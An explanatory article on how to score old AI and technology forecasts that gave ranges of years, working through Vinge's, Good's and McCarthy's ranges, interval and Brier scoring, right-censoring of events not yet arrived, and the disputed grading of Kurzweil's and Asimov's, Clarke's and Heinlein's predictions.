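# Scoring old predictions about AI and technology that gave a range of years

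## What does a forecaster commit to by naming a range of years?

A technology forecast is a claim about what people will be able to build and by when. Forecasters may give a single year, called a point forecast, or a range of years in which they expect the event to fall. Predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do roughly all kinds of human intellectual work, have come in both forms. A range is more informative because its width gives some idea of how unsure the forecaster was, and after enough time a reader can count how often such ranges included the true date.

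Forecasters have seldom said how confident they were. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that most included little or no statement of confidence. Without one, readers can't judge a forecaster's record. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good record if they claimed 50% confidence but a bad one if they claimed 90%.

A well-known range of this kind comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether through AI, computer networks, links between people and machines, or biology. He then recalled the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already. The deadline for "thirty years from now"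 moves each time someone repeats the phrase, so Vinge gave calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In 2003 he added a line, printed in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, saying roughly that he still thought the range reasonable, but he never gave a probability for it.

### What "surprised" could mean

A range with a probability attached is a credible interval. Someone who gives 2035 to 2060 as an 80% credible interval claims a four-in-five chance that the true date lies inside. Vinge gave a range without a probability, so his is only an implied interval. A later reader has to supply the probability, and then treats the range as if Vinge had stated that probability.

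Coverage is the share of a set of ranges that turned out to contain the true date. Forecasters are well calibrated when their coverage matches the probability they stated. If someone publishes ten 80% ranges, about eight should contain the true date. Seven or nine would be no cause for concern, but five would be, because a calibrated forecaster gets five or fewer right only about 3% of the time if the events are independent. A forecaster who keeps getting only five right is giving ranges too narrow for the stated confidence, a very common habit that psychologists call overprecision. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which students gave 98% ranges for uncertain quantities. The ranges missed the true value 42% of the time instead of the expected 2%.

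The meaning of Vinge's sentence depends heavily on the probability he left unstated, as the three readings in the table show. The table is based on the assumption that he split the probability outside his range evenly between the years before it and the years after it.

| Chance inside 2005–2030 | Chance before 2005 | Chance after 2030, or never | Misses to expect in ten such ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
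| 50% | 25% | 25% | 5 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 1 |

If Vinge meant 50%, he committed himself to very little, and "surprised" is an odd word for something as likely as not. A 90% reading commits him to much more, mainly because of the words "or never". He conceded in the same paper that "maybe it won't happen at all", and he took the possibility seriously enough to discuss the philosophical arguments against thinking machines and the chance that 1992 hardware fell short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. To hold 90%, he would have had to give "never" and every date after 2030 a combined probability of 5%, or at most 10% if he ruled out an early arrival. Something near 80% fits the text better, though nothing in it excludes 70%.

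Vinge may also have meant either that an early date and a late date would each surprise him, or that the two together were improbable. If "surprised" means a chance under 10%, the probability of the window is more than 80% on the first reading and more than 90% on the second. Taken literally, his sentence is only about when the event would occur if it did, so someone could agree with it and still think there was a fair chance that the event would never happen.

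Research in palliative care partly tests what people mean by "surprised". Doctors there screen patients with the Surprise Question, which asks whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 12 months. In *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021) asked 250 family doctors in six European countries this question about twenty invented patients, and also asked for each patient's chance of dying as a percentage. On average, the doctors would no longer be surprised by a death once they put the risk above 49.8%. This threshold varied widely between doctors (the standard deviation was 22.7 points), and the national averages ran from 40.6% in the Netherlands to 57% in Italy. More than half of the doctors contradicted themselves by saying they would be surprised if one patient died but not if another died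 whose risk they had put lower.

The 49.8% is the probability at which a death would no longer have surprised the doctors. Any death they rated lower, including one at 10%, would have surprised them. If the same threshold applies to Vinge, he gave his window a probability of at least about one half, but the result doesn't show how much higher he would have gone. Even that minimum doesn't hold if he judged the periods before and after the window separately, since he could then have given each almost half.

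*The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 groups of patients, 68,829 people in all. Of the patients whose death within a given period would have surprised the clinician, about 11% died in that period anyway, compared with 40% of the others. The 11% figure seems to support a reading near 90%, but it depends heavily on the overall death rate in those groups, and nobody has a comparable base rate for superhuman intelligence.

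### Ranges that look alike

So far the range has stood for one person's uncertainty about one date, but other ranges written the same way mean something else.

When each expert on a panel gives a single best year, the quartile range is the span between the two years that enclose the middle half of the answers. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published its expert panels' technology dates in this form in the 1960s. The quartile range measures disagreement among the experts. It is wide if twenty experts are each certain of a different year, but zero years wide if they all answer 1985, even if each of them privately allows for anything from 1970 to never. No panel member has to believe that the date has a 50% chance of falling in the range, so it is not any expert's credible interval, and a poor score for such ranges does not show that any single expert was overprecise.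 The wording of a forecast often doesn't show whether its range came from one person's doubt or a panel's disagreement, as in this 1964 forecast from Open Philanthropy's collection: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988."

A forecaster may also define a range by a ratio. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the published version of a December 1958 lecture at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That is 13⅓ to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989 if one counts from 1959. His best guess, 1979, is about seven years after the early end of the range and ten years before the late end. Estimates of how long a job will take are often lopsided in this way, because a twenty-year project can overrun by thirty years but cannot finish thirty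 years early. The lopsidedness hardly matters with a factor of 1½. With a factor of three, the range would run from about 7 to 60 years, and a reader who took its midpoint as the best guess would think the forecaster meant 33 years instead of 20. Vinge's window has the same ambiguity on a small scale. It began 12 years ahead and ended 37 years ahead, so its centre is 2017 if he was thinking in years and 2014 if he was thinking in ratios.

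Good adds the condition "if it is done during the next 100 years", and he thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that this condition would be met. A forecaster who gives a conditional range commits to less than it may seem. If Good would have given his range an 80% chance once the condition was met, and "odds on" meant 60%, then he gave an artificial brain a 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, chance of arriving between 1972 and 1989. If "odds on" meant 90%, the chance was 72%. The condition also changes what counts as a failure. The range would be a miss if the first artificial brain arrived in 2040, but it couldn't be scored if none had arrived by 2059, because the condition would not have been met.

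### Getting numbers out of words

The doctors' trouble with "surprised" is one case of a general problem with verbal probabilities, the words people use in place of percentages. Official bodies have defined these words, but their definitions differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% at NATO. Individual interpretations vary much more. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, ten of nineteen professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. One suggested explanation is that professionals already consider a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high. People may well talk about superhuman machines in the same way. Printing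 a conversion table does not solve the problem. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites experiments in which readers who had the IPCC's table in front of them came only slightly closer to its definitions.

Paul Lehner and his co-workers, most of them at the non-profit research contractor MITRE, tried to work with this vagueness by averaging over several readers. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012), the researchers pull every predicted event out of a document. Several readers then write down the probability that the document conveys for each event, setting aside their own opinions. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor those probabilities, judge whether each event happened. The researchers then score the averaged probabilities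 as if the document's writers had stated them.

They tried it on fourteen political forecasts, including two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates, which yielded 237 events. The readers agreed fairly well (a correlation of about 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement), though one reader's numbers averaged 0.71 and another's 0.62. For the 187 events with a usable outcome, the inferred probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. Of 51 events that the readers placed near 90%, 41 happened. These results fall between those of two earlier studies in which analysts gave the numbers themselves. A reader who knows that an event happened may find more confidence in the text than its author put there. To check for this, the readers wrote down their numbers for three of the documents before the outcomes were known. Calibration was about the same,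 with an average gap of 13 points, compared with 12 for the documents they read afterwards.

This is decent evidence that a group of readers can recover something usable from vague prose, but it applies only partly to Vinge's prediction. The forecasts in the documents covered a few years at most, dealt with events that either happened or did not, and gave no ranges of dates. Lehner and colleagues also left out conditional forecasts, so they would have excluded Good's sentence. Open Philanthropy wanted much more validation before relying on the method.

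### Does the reader invent the confidence?

A blunter objection is that Vinge never said 80%, and better averaging does not answer it. A reader who assigns 80% to his window and then calls it overprecise is criticizing him for a claim that the reader made up. Vinge may not have had any number in mind.

Research on how people use ranges in conversation gives the objection some force. Speakers want to be useful as well as right, and listeners reward usefulness. In earlier work, Yaniv and Foster told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and showed them two estimates, 140–150 and 50–300. Ninety per cent preferred the narrow one, even though it excluded the true number. In their 1997 experiments, Yaniv and Foster asked 44 students to answer 42 factual questions as if a friend had asked in casual talk, choosing whatever precision felt comfortable. The students' ranges contained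 the truth 55% of the time, or 46% excluding answers where a student had marked the entire scale. A separate group was asked for 95% ranges. Their ranges were not significantly wider and contained the truth 43% of the time.

That last result weakens the objection. Asking for a probability hardly changed what people wrote down, so ranges with and without a stated probability may differ less than the objection implies. The result also shows a risk in scoring old forecasts. If an ordinary conversational range contains the true answer about half the time, then reading such ranges at 90% will almost automatically produce a verdict of overprecision. Yaniv and Foster prefer to treat a range as a hint about the size of the likely error. In the casual-talk experiment, the typical error, measured from the middle of the range, was about 0.7 of its width. For Vinge's 25-year range, that would mean a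 typical error of about 17 years either side of 2017, although students guessing at facts in an almanac are a weak basis for the comparison.

The best reply to the objection is to score the ranges at several assumed confidence levels and keep only the conclusions that hold at all of them. Suppose six of ten independent implied intervals contained the true date. If they were 50% intervals, six is slightly more than expected. At 80% the result is a little poor, since a calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer about one time in eight. At 90% it is very poor, since that would happen only about one time in eighty. The charge of overprecision therefore depends on which level the reader assumes, and it should be dropped. If only one of the ten had contained the true date, the charge would hold at all three levels, because even at 50% a result that bad happens only about one time in a hundred.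 Some findings don't depend on an assumed level. For example, if nearly all the misses were events that came later than the ranges allowed, the forecasters' dates were too early, whatever confidence they had in mind.

Ranges pooled from many forecasters have no single target for their joint coverage, because one forecaster's "surprised" may mean 60% confidence in the range and another's 95%. The fair test of overprecision for such a set uses the lowest confidence level consistent with the wording, which is about 50% for a sentence like Vinge's.

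## How is a range of years scored, and what if the event has not happened yet?

The simplest score for a set of ranges is its coverage. Luck moves the number of hits, the ranges that contain the true date, up and down, so a scorer also needs to know how often a calibrated forecaster would do as badly by chance. If each range has probability p of containing its date and the events are independent, the chance of exactly k hits in n ranges is

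C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k ranges out of n. The binomial check adds up this chance for k and for every smaller number of hits. With twenty 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would get twelve or fewer hits about 3% of the time. Six hits in ten is the same coverage but much weaker evidence of a fault, since a record that poor comes up about one time in eight.

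US bank regulators adopted the same check in the 1990s. Banks estimated the trading loss they should exceed on only 1% of days, and regulators counted how often losses had exceeded it over the last 250 trading days. The regulators accepted up to four such days and called the bank's model inaccurate at ten. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) tested how well the check detects inaccurate models. In 1,000 simulations, Lopez generated returns from a known process and applied the check to seven models that differed from it. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the check rejected five of the seven in fewer than a third of the simulations. Only some of those five were close to the known process.

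Technology forecasters rarely leave anywhere near 250 cases to score. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time is seriously overprecise. With a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the binomial check would detect this only 37% of the time from ten ranges and about 71% of the time from thirty. Passing the check on a short record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's ranges are wide enough.

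A forecaster's ranges can have the correct coverage overall and still be unreliable on one subject. Suppose a forecaster gave twenty 80% ranges, and the sixteen about aircraft all contained the truth while the four about computers all missed. The coverage is exactly 80%, but nobody should trust the next range about computers. For this reason Lopez also describes a stricter test, due to the economist Peter Christoffersen, which requires that the number of misses is right and that the misses don't cluster.

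A forecaster can also get the right coverage without knowing anything. If eight of ten ranges run from today to the year 10,000 and the other two cover a single day each, about 80% will contain the event. A miss by one year also counts the same as a miss by fifty.

### Charging for width and distance

The interval score deals with both problems. It applies to a central range, one that leaves equal probability at each end. Call the probability outside the range α, so that an 80% range has α = 0.2, and call the ends of the range l and u. The forecaster is then claiming a 10% chance that the event comes before l and a 10% chance that it comes after u. If the true date is x, the score is

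- u − l, if x falls inside the range;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − x), if x comes before l;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(x − u), if x comes after u.

The score is the width of the range in years, plus a penalty for each year by which the range misses, and lower scores are better. Each year of miss adds 4 years to the score for a 50% range, 10 for an 80% range and 20 for a 90% range, so forecasters who claim more confidence get a larger penalty for being wrong. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, credit this kind of score to a 1972 paper by Robert Winkler. It has since become common in epidemiology. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommended scores of this type for comparing research teams' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, which were given as sets of ranges.

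The penalty of 2/α makes the score proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster has ended an 80% range at 2050 and is considering 2051 instead. The extra year of width always adds 1 penalty point, but it removes 10 if the event comes later. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of a later date is above 10%. The forecaster does best to end the range where the chance of a later date is exactly 10%, which is where an honest 80% range ends. The same reasoning applies to the early end.

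Simpler penalties don't have this property. Suppose a scorer adds a flat 10 points to the width for any miss, however large. A forecaster who believes an 80% range is 17 years wide expects to score 17 + 0.2 × 10, or 19. Naming a single year would score 10 at worst, so forecasters would soon all give single years. Askanazi and colleagues call this the Casella paradox and find that it typically affects scores that trade width against coverage at a fixed rate.

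Some forecasters give one date with a probability attached, such as "a 90% chance by 2060". The pinball score, also called the quantile score, measures the error in such a forecast. If the forecaster gives probability a that the event will happen by date q, and it happens at date x, the score is a × (x − q) when x is later than q and (1 − a) × (q − x) when x is earlier. At 90%, each year the event comes after the forecast date adds 0.9 to the score, and each year it comes before adds 0.1. At 50%, the score is half the distance between the forecast and the true date. The interval score is the sum of the pinball scores for the two ends of the range, multiplied by 2/α.

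The Brier score tests a forecast against whether the event had happened by a fixed date, regardless of exactly when it happened. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event had happened and 0 if it had not. Someone who gave a 90% chance by 2020 scores 0.01 if the event had happened by then and 0.81 if it had not. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, points out that always answering 50% scores exactly 0.25, so a higher average is worse than having no opinion. Averaging the Brier score over every possible cut-off date gives the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the accuracy of the whole forecast. A scorer can't compute it from a range alone, because a range gives only two points on the forecaster's probability curve.

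### Two old ranges

In 1959, I. J. Good gave a range of 1972 to 1989. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1977 interview found by Muehlhauser (2016) that the job would take "five to 500 years", or until some time between 1982 and 2477. Suppose that both men were 80% confident in their ranges, that Good's condition was met, and that neither man's machine had appeared by the end of 2026, so the earliest possible arrival is 2027.

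Good's range is 17 years wide and ended 38 years before 2027, so his score is at least 17 + 10 × 38 = 397. McCarthy's range is 495 years wide, so he scores 495 even if the event falls inside it. Lower scores are better, so Good is ahead of McCarthy on this measure, even though Good was wrong by at least 38 years and McCarthy may well turn out to be right.

That result depends on counting in calendar years. The alternative is to take the logarithm of the years elapsed since each forecast, so that ratios count instead of differences. Good's range then runs from ln 13⅓ to ln 30, a width of 0.81, and an arrival in 2027, 68 years after his forecast, misses it by ln(68/30), or 0.82. He scores at least 0.81 + 10 × 0.82, or about 9.0. If the event falls inside McCarthy's range, his score is just the width of that range, ln(500/5), or 4.6, which reverses the order of the two forecasters.

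Both calculations are legitimate. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that a score stays proper if the scorer first converts forecasts and outcomes to any scale that keeps them in the same order. On a logarithmic scale, the score measures relative error, which can change how forecasters rank. Rankings did change when Bosse and colleagues rescored the teams in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

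The choice between the scales depends on what the score is for. Someone planning a pension or a research budget loses about as much from each extra year of error, which is an argument for calendar years. But in calendar years, every century McCarthy left open adds to his penalty, and an average over many forecasts would mostly reflect the few longest ranges. If nine ranges score 20 each and the tenth is McCarthy's, the average is 67.5. Logarithms suit a comparison of how well people judged the difficulty of the task, since being wrong by a factor of two counts the same at five years as at fifty. They also fit Good's wording, because he gave his uncertainty as a factor. Their weakness is in short forecasts, where predicting one year for something that takes two counts as just as bad a mistake as predicting thirty for something that takes sixty. Bosse and colleagues suggest using logarithmic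 scores alongside ordinary ones, and for dates that seems right, because a scorer who reports only one scale can choose the one on which a preferred forecaster wins.

The assumed confidence matters as much as the scale. At 50% confidence, the penalty for a miss falls from 10 per year to 4, so Good's minimum score drops to 17 + 4 × 38 = 169. McCarthy is penalized only for the width of his range, so his score stays the same.

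| Scale and assumed confidence | Good, 1972–1989 | McCarthy, 1982–2477 | Good does worse if arrival comes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, 80% | at least 397 | 495 | 2036 |
| Calendar years, 50% | at least 169 | 495 | 2108 |
| Logarithm of years elapsed, 80% | at least 9.0 | 4.6 | 2002 |
| Logarithm of years elapsed, 50% | at least 4.1 | 4.6 | 2036 |

McCarthy's scores assume an arrival by 2477. Good is already behind only on the logarithmic scale at 80%. He is ahead for now in the other three rows, but in two of them he would fall behind if the event took more than another decade. Good's range is a miss in every row, but whether he forecast better or worse than McCarthy depends on the scale and the confidence level, and neither man specified these.

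The charge of 2/α is correct only if the forecaster left equal probability at each end of the range. Suppose Good's 80% left a 5% chance of an earlier date and 15% of a later one. The correct charge for lateness is then 1/0.15, or about 6.7 per year, and his minimum falls to about 270. If he instead left 15% early and 5% late, the charge is 20 per year and his minimum is 777, which puts him behind McCarthy even in calendar years. Askanazi and colleagues examined how to compare two sets of ranges when the scorer knows the stated confidence but not how each forecaster divided the remaining probability. They found the problem "difficult, and perhaps unsolvable", and recommend that forecasters give full probability distributions instead. Old forecasts that gave only years are even harder to score, because the confidence is missing too.

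Bracher and colleagues describe the weighted interval score, which also gives Good credit for stating a range around his best guess of 1979. It averages the error of the best guess with the scores of one or more ranges, so the result is comparable to a plain error in years. If the event happens in 2027, Good's best guess alone is off by 48 years. Including his 80% range lowers the score to about 42. The range improves his score by only about six years because it extended just ten years past his best guess.

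### Dates that nobody knows yet

Good's 397 is a minimum because his machine has not arrived yet. Medical statisticians often have the same difficulty. When a cancer study ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that these patients lived at least that long. Statisticians call such data right-censored and keep the survivors in the analysis as partial information, because dropping them would make the disease look deadlier than it is. An AGI forecast whose event has not happened is also right-censored. If nothing arrives in 2027, Good's minimum rises to 407, and by 2030 it would be 427.

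Scoring only the predictions whose events have happened favours forecasters who predict too early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated 10,000 products that broke down after varying numbers of months and invented five forecasters. One knew more than two of the others and used the knowledge correctly. Another had the same knowledge but always predicted breakdowns too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When the researchers scored only those, the forecaster with the early bias came first, with an average penalty of 0.237 against 0.315 for the one who used the knowledge correctly, because the scored products were the ones that had failed early. A history of technology forecasts that leaves out everything still unbuilt would favour optimists in the same way.

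Taggart and colleagues solve this by choosing a cut-off date, moving any later date back to it in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applying the usual formula. When they did this with ranges in the simulation, at cut-offs of 6 and 12 months, the forecaster who was right by design scored best both times.

With a cut-off at 2027, Good's range stays the same and the outcome becomes 2027, so he still scores 397. McCarthy's range shrinks to 1982–2027, which has the outcome at its very edge, and he scores 45. In plain calendar years and at 80%, McCarthy is now far ahead of Good, whereas without the cut-off he scored 495 to Good's 397. The cut-off lowers his score by leaving out the 450 years after 2027, because no one has yet seen how they turn out.

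Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The cut-off score measures how well a forecast would have served people whose decisions fell before 2027. For them, "not yet" was the right answer, and McCarthy's range left plenty of room for it. The score can't show whether his upper limit of 500 years was sensible, since "five to 5,000 years" would also have scored 45. The interim order could also change. If the machine arrived in 2030, the full scores would be 427 for Good and 495 for McCarthy, putting Good ahead again. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation, too, two of the forecasters changed places when the cut-off moved from 6 months to 12.

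The scorer has to apply the cut-off in the same way to every forecast. A careless scorer might fill in the missing arrival date from the forecast itself, for example by assuming that McCarthy's machine will arrive when he expected. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, tested scores that fill in missing data from the forecast being scored, and found that they can rank a worse forecast above the true one. Their own method censors each forecast in the same way as the data before scoring it, and in their experiments it ranked the true forecast first. It works for the pinball score, the Brier score and several others.

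A forecast of an average date cannot be scored fairly until the event happens. Two forecasters may agree about every year up to 2027 but disagree about whether the rest of the probability lies in the 2030s or the 2300s. Their average dates then differ by centuries, yet nothing observed before 2027 could show which forecast is better. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score based on censored outcomes can fairly judge averages, though fair scores exist for medians and for the ends of ranges. Anyone who collects forecasts of AGI should therefore ask for the date by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of arriving, rather than the average date.

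The cut-off also deals with events that may never happen. Without one, an event that never happens has an infinite arrival date, and every finite range gets an infinite penalty. With a cut-off at 2027, "never" and "in 2300" both count as "not before 2027".

The Brier score is often the most convenient measure for events with no date, since it needs only a deadline that has passed. If Good's range was a central 80% range and his hundred-year condition was met, as the earlier calculations assumed, he gave a 90% chance of an artificial brain by 1989 and scores 0.81, which is very bad. If we instead read "odds on" as a 60% chance that the condition would be met, his overall chance for 1989 was 54%. His score is then 0.29, which is mediocre and not much worse than the 0.25 that someone with no opinion would get by saying 50%.

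### Why the count is all misses until arrival

A range counts as a hit only if the event happens within it, but it can become a miss once its last year passes without the event. As long as there is no AGI, every settled range for its arrival is therefore a miss, and coverage is zero however good the forecasters were.

Suppose twenty people each gave an 80% range for the same event. By 2026 the event has not happened, and five of the ranges have ended. All five are misses, which has a chance of about one in 3,000 under the binomial check, so the forecasters look very poor. If the event then happens in 2035, inside all fifteen remaining ranges, the same forecasts score fifteen out of twenty, or 75%. The early score was so low because, until the event happens, the only ranges that can be scored are those that ended too soon.

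The five misses still count, and Good deserves the penalty for his failed range. But his failure is no evidence about the confidence of people whose ranges run to 2060. The claim that "no range for AGI has ever been right" would be true until AGI arrives, even if most published ranges were about to come true.

When forecasts cover many different technologies, the scorer can count each range only after its last year has passed. By then the scorer knows whether it was a hit or a miss, even if the technology still doesn't exist. The scorer leaves out ranges that haven't ended, even if the event has already happened within them, because otherwise early successes would be counted years before failures from forecasts made at the same time. This doesn't help when all the forecasts are about a single event that hasn't happened, since every range that has ended is a miss.

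A forecast that gives a range of years can be partly scored before the range ends, because it makes two claims, that the event will probably not happen before the first year and that it will probably happen by the last. Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030, and the event did not happen before 2005. If he gave an earlier date a 10% chance, his Brier score for the first claim is 0.01. That score is more impressive if other people at the time expected the event sooner. On the same 10% assumption, McCarthy also scores 0.01 for saying in 1977 that it would probably take at least five years, but few people would have disputed that.

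### Many forecasts of one event

The binomial check assumes that each range is a separate trial, but forecasts of the same event all depend on the same outcome.

Suppose ten people give the same 80% range for an event and are perfectly calibrated, so the event has an 80% chance of falling inside it. There is then an 80% chance that all ten are right and a 20% chance that all ten are wrong. The binomial check treats ten misses as independent and puts their chance at 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, when the true chance is one in five. A scorer who relied on the check would wrongly conclude that all ten forecasters were grossly overprecise, on evidence no stronger than a single miss.

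Real forecasters differ, so their ranges don't all succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians have a formula for such in-between cases, which arise whenever they sample people in groups, such as pupils from the same classroom. If n observations come in groups of m, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within a group. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, applies the formula to the share of a population that falls below a cutoff. When the members of each group are identical, ρ is 1 and the formula simply counts the groups. In one of Noonan's examples, 200 observations in groups of four then carry as much information as 50. Twenty ranges for one event form a single group. With ρ = 1 they are worth one observation, with ρ = 0.5 about two, and even with ρ = 0.2 only about four.

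Noonan also shows that the relevant correlation is between the yes-or-no results, not between the underlying numbers. In one constructed case, the numbers in a pair are uncorrelated, but whether they fall below the cutoff has a correlation of 0.44. For date ranges, forecasters who named very different years can look independent and still be wrong together. Someone who said 1970 to 1990 and someone who said 1995 to 2020 gave ranges that don't overlap, but both are wrong if the event comes after 2026.

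More forecasts of the same event therefore add little, and a useful test of calibration needs many events. Even then, the number of ranges can overstate the evidence if hits on the same technology are correlated. For example, if there are thirty ranges, six for each of five technologies, and the correlation between hits on the same technology is 0.6, they provide as much evidence as 30 / (1 + 5 × 0.6), or 7.5, independent ranges. Even ten independent ranges would expose the overprecise forecaster only 37% of the time.

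## Who decides whether a prediction came true?

To compute any score in the last section, someone must first decide when the prediction came true, or at least whether it did. With old forecasts this is often the hardest step, because the wording is loose and the forecaster rarely said who should judge.

The best-documented case is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book he wrote in the 1990s. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure his admirers have often repeated.

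The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted outside opinions on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a volunteering website. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019. Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, published a much harsher grading in 2022.

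| Grading | Predictions | Graders | Rule | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | slightly late still counts | 86% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | true or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia, 2013 | for 2009 | a second group of volunteers | true or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | true or weakly true in 2019 | 24% |
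| Luu, 2022 | 59 for various years | Luu | literally true, on time | 7% |

### Where the gap comes from

The top and bottom rows score different sets of predictions. Luu used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which drew on several books and started with a voice-activated typewriter by 1985. He found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 if he included some borderline cases. The comparison between Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers is fairer, because both graded predictions from the same book for the same year.

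Lateness explains a small part of that difference. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a couple of years, and without the twelve predictions in that category his score is 78%. He defends counting them by citing a bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passed in 2033, he would lose the money, but he asks whose vision would then have been right, since Kapor expected it to take centuries if it happened at all. This is a good argument for measuring how late a prediction was, as the interval score does, but a poor one for recording a late prediction as correct.

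A larger part of the disagreement comes from how the graders interpreted the words. Kurzweil had predicted personal computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing among his evidence a line of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He also marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting music players and cameras as computers, arguing that the original passage was about devices of all kinds. On translating telephones, Kurzweil and Luu both knew that the software existed but disagreed about how well it had to work. Kurzweil pointed to phone apps that were already popular in late 2009. Luu rejected a similar prediction for the early 2000s because such translation was hopeless in 2010 and still comically bad in 2022.

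Graders also have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Splitting the sentence this way gives a hit and a miss instead of a single miss. If each part of a three-part prediction has an independent 80% chance of being right, the forecaster will be right 80% of the time on average when the parts are graded separately, but only 51% of the time when all three must be right.

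However, splitting can't explain most of Kurzweil's lead. Even if Armstrong's 172 statements were Kurzweil's 147 with some split up, and all 25 extra statements were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of the total, far above 42%. The rest of the gap must come from different readings of the words or different beliefs about the world in 2009. Some of those beliefs may have favoured Kurzweil unfairly and some may have hurt him, because a volunteer who has never heard of an obscure product will mark a true prediction false.

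Kurzweil is not unusual in giving himself high marks. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a post by another professional futurist, reports a self-graded 66% "correct" and 22% "essentially correct", or 88% in total, for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2025.

Outside graders' verdicts still depend on their instructions. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong (2020) told volunteers to ignore how easy a prediction was, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. The instructions also excused errors in timing if the prediction was vague: a major pandemic predicted for 2018 would count as false or weakly false, but one predicted for "around 2018" would count as true or weakly true, despite being two years off.

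The way the volunteers' answers were combined also changed the 2019 result. About 12% of all the individual marks were "true" and about half were "false". Luu objected that these pooled marks could mislead because some volunteers had skipped statements. He averaged the marks for each statement instead, and only 3 of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true", while 32 (30%) rounded to "false". Both shares fell mostly because averaging moves contested statements towards the middle of the scale. For example, if 29 of 34 volunteers say "true" and five say "false", the average rounds to "weakly true".

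### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein to find out whether thoughtful people could predict technology decades ahead. He chose these writers because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and hired contractors to help with the scoring. It marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and paid readers $5 for each entry they persuaded it to correct. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, left the middle group out of his hit rates. The last two columns below give the hit rates with that group counted as wrong and as right.

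| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the middle group | Middle group wrong | Middle group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

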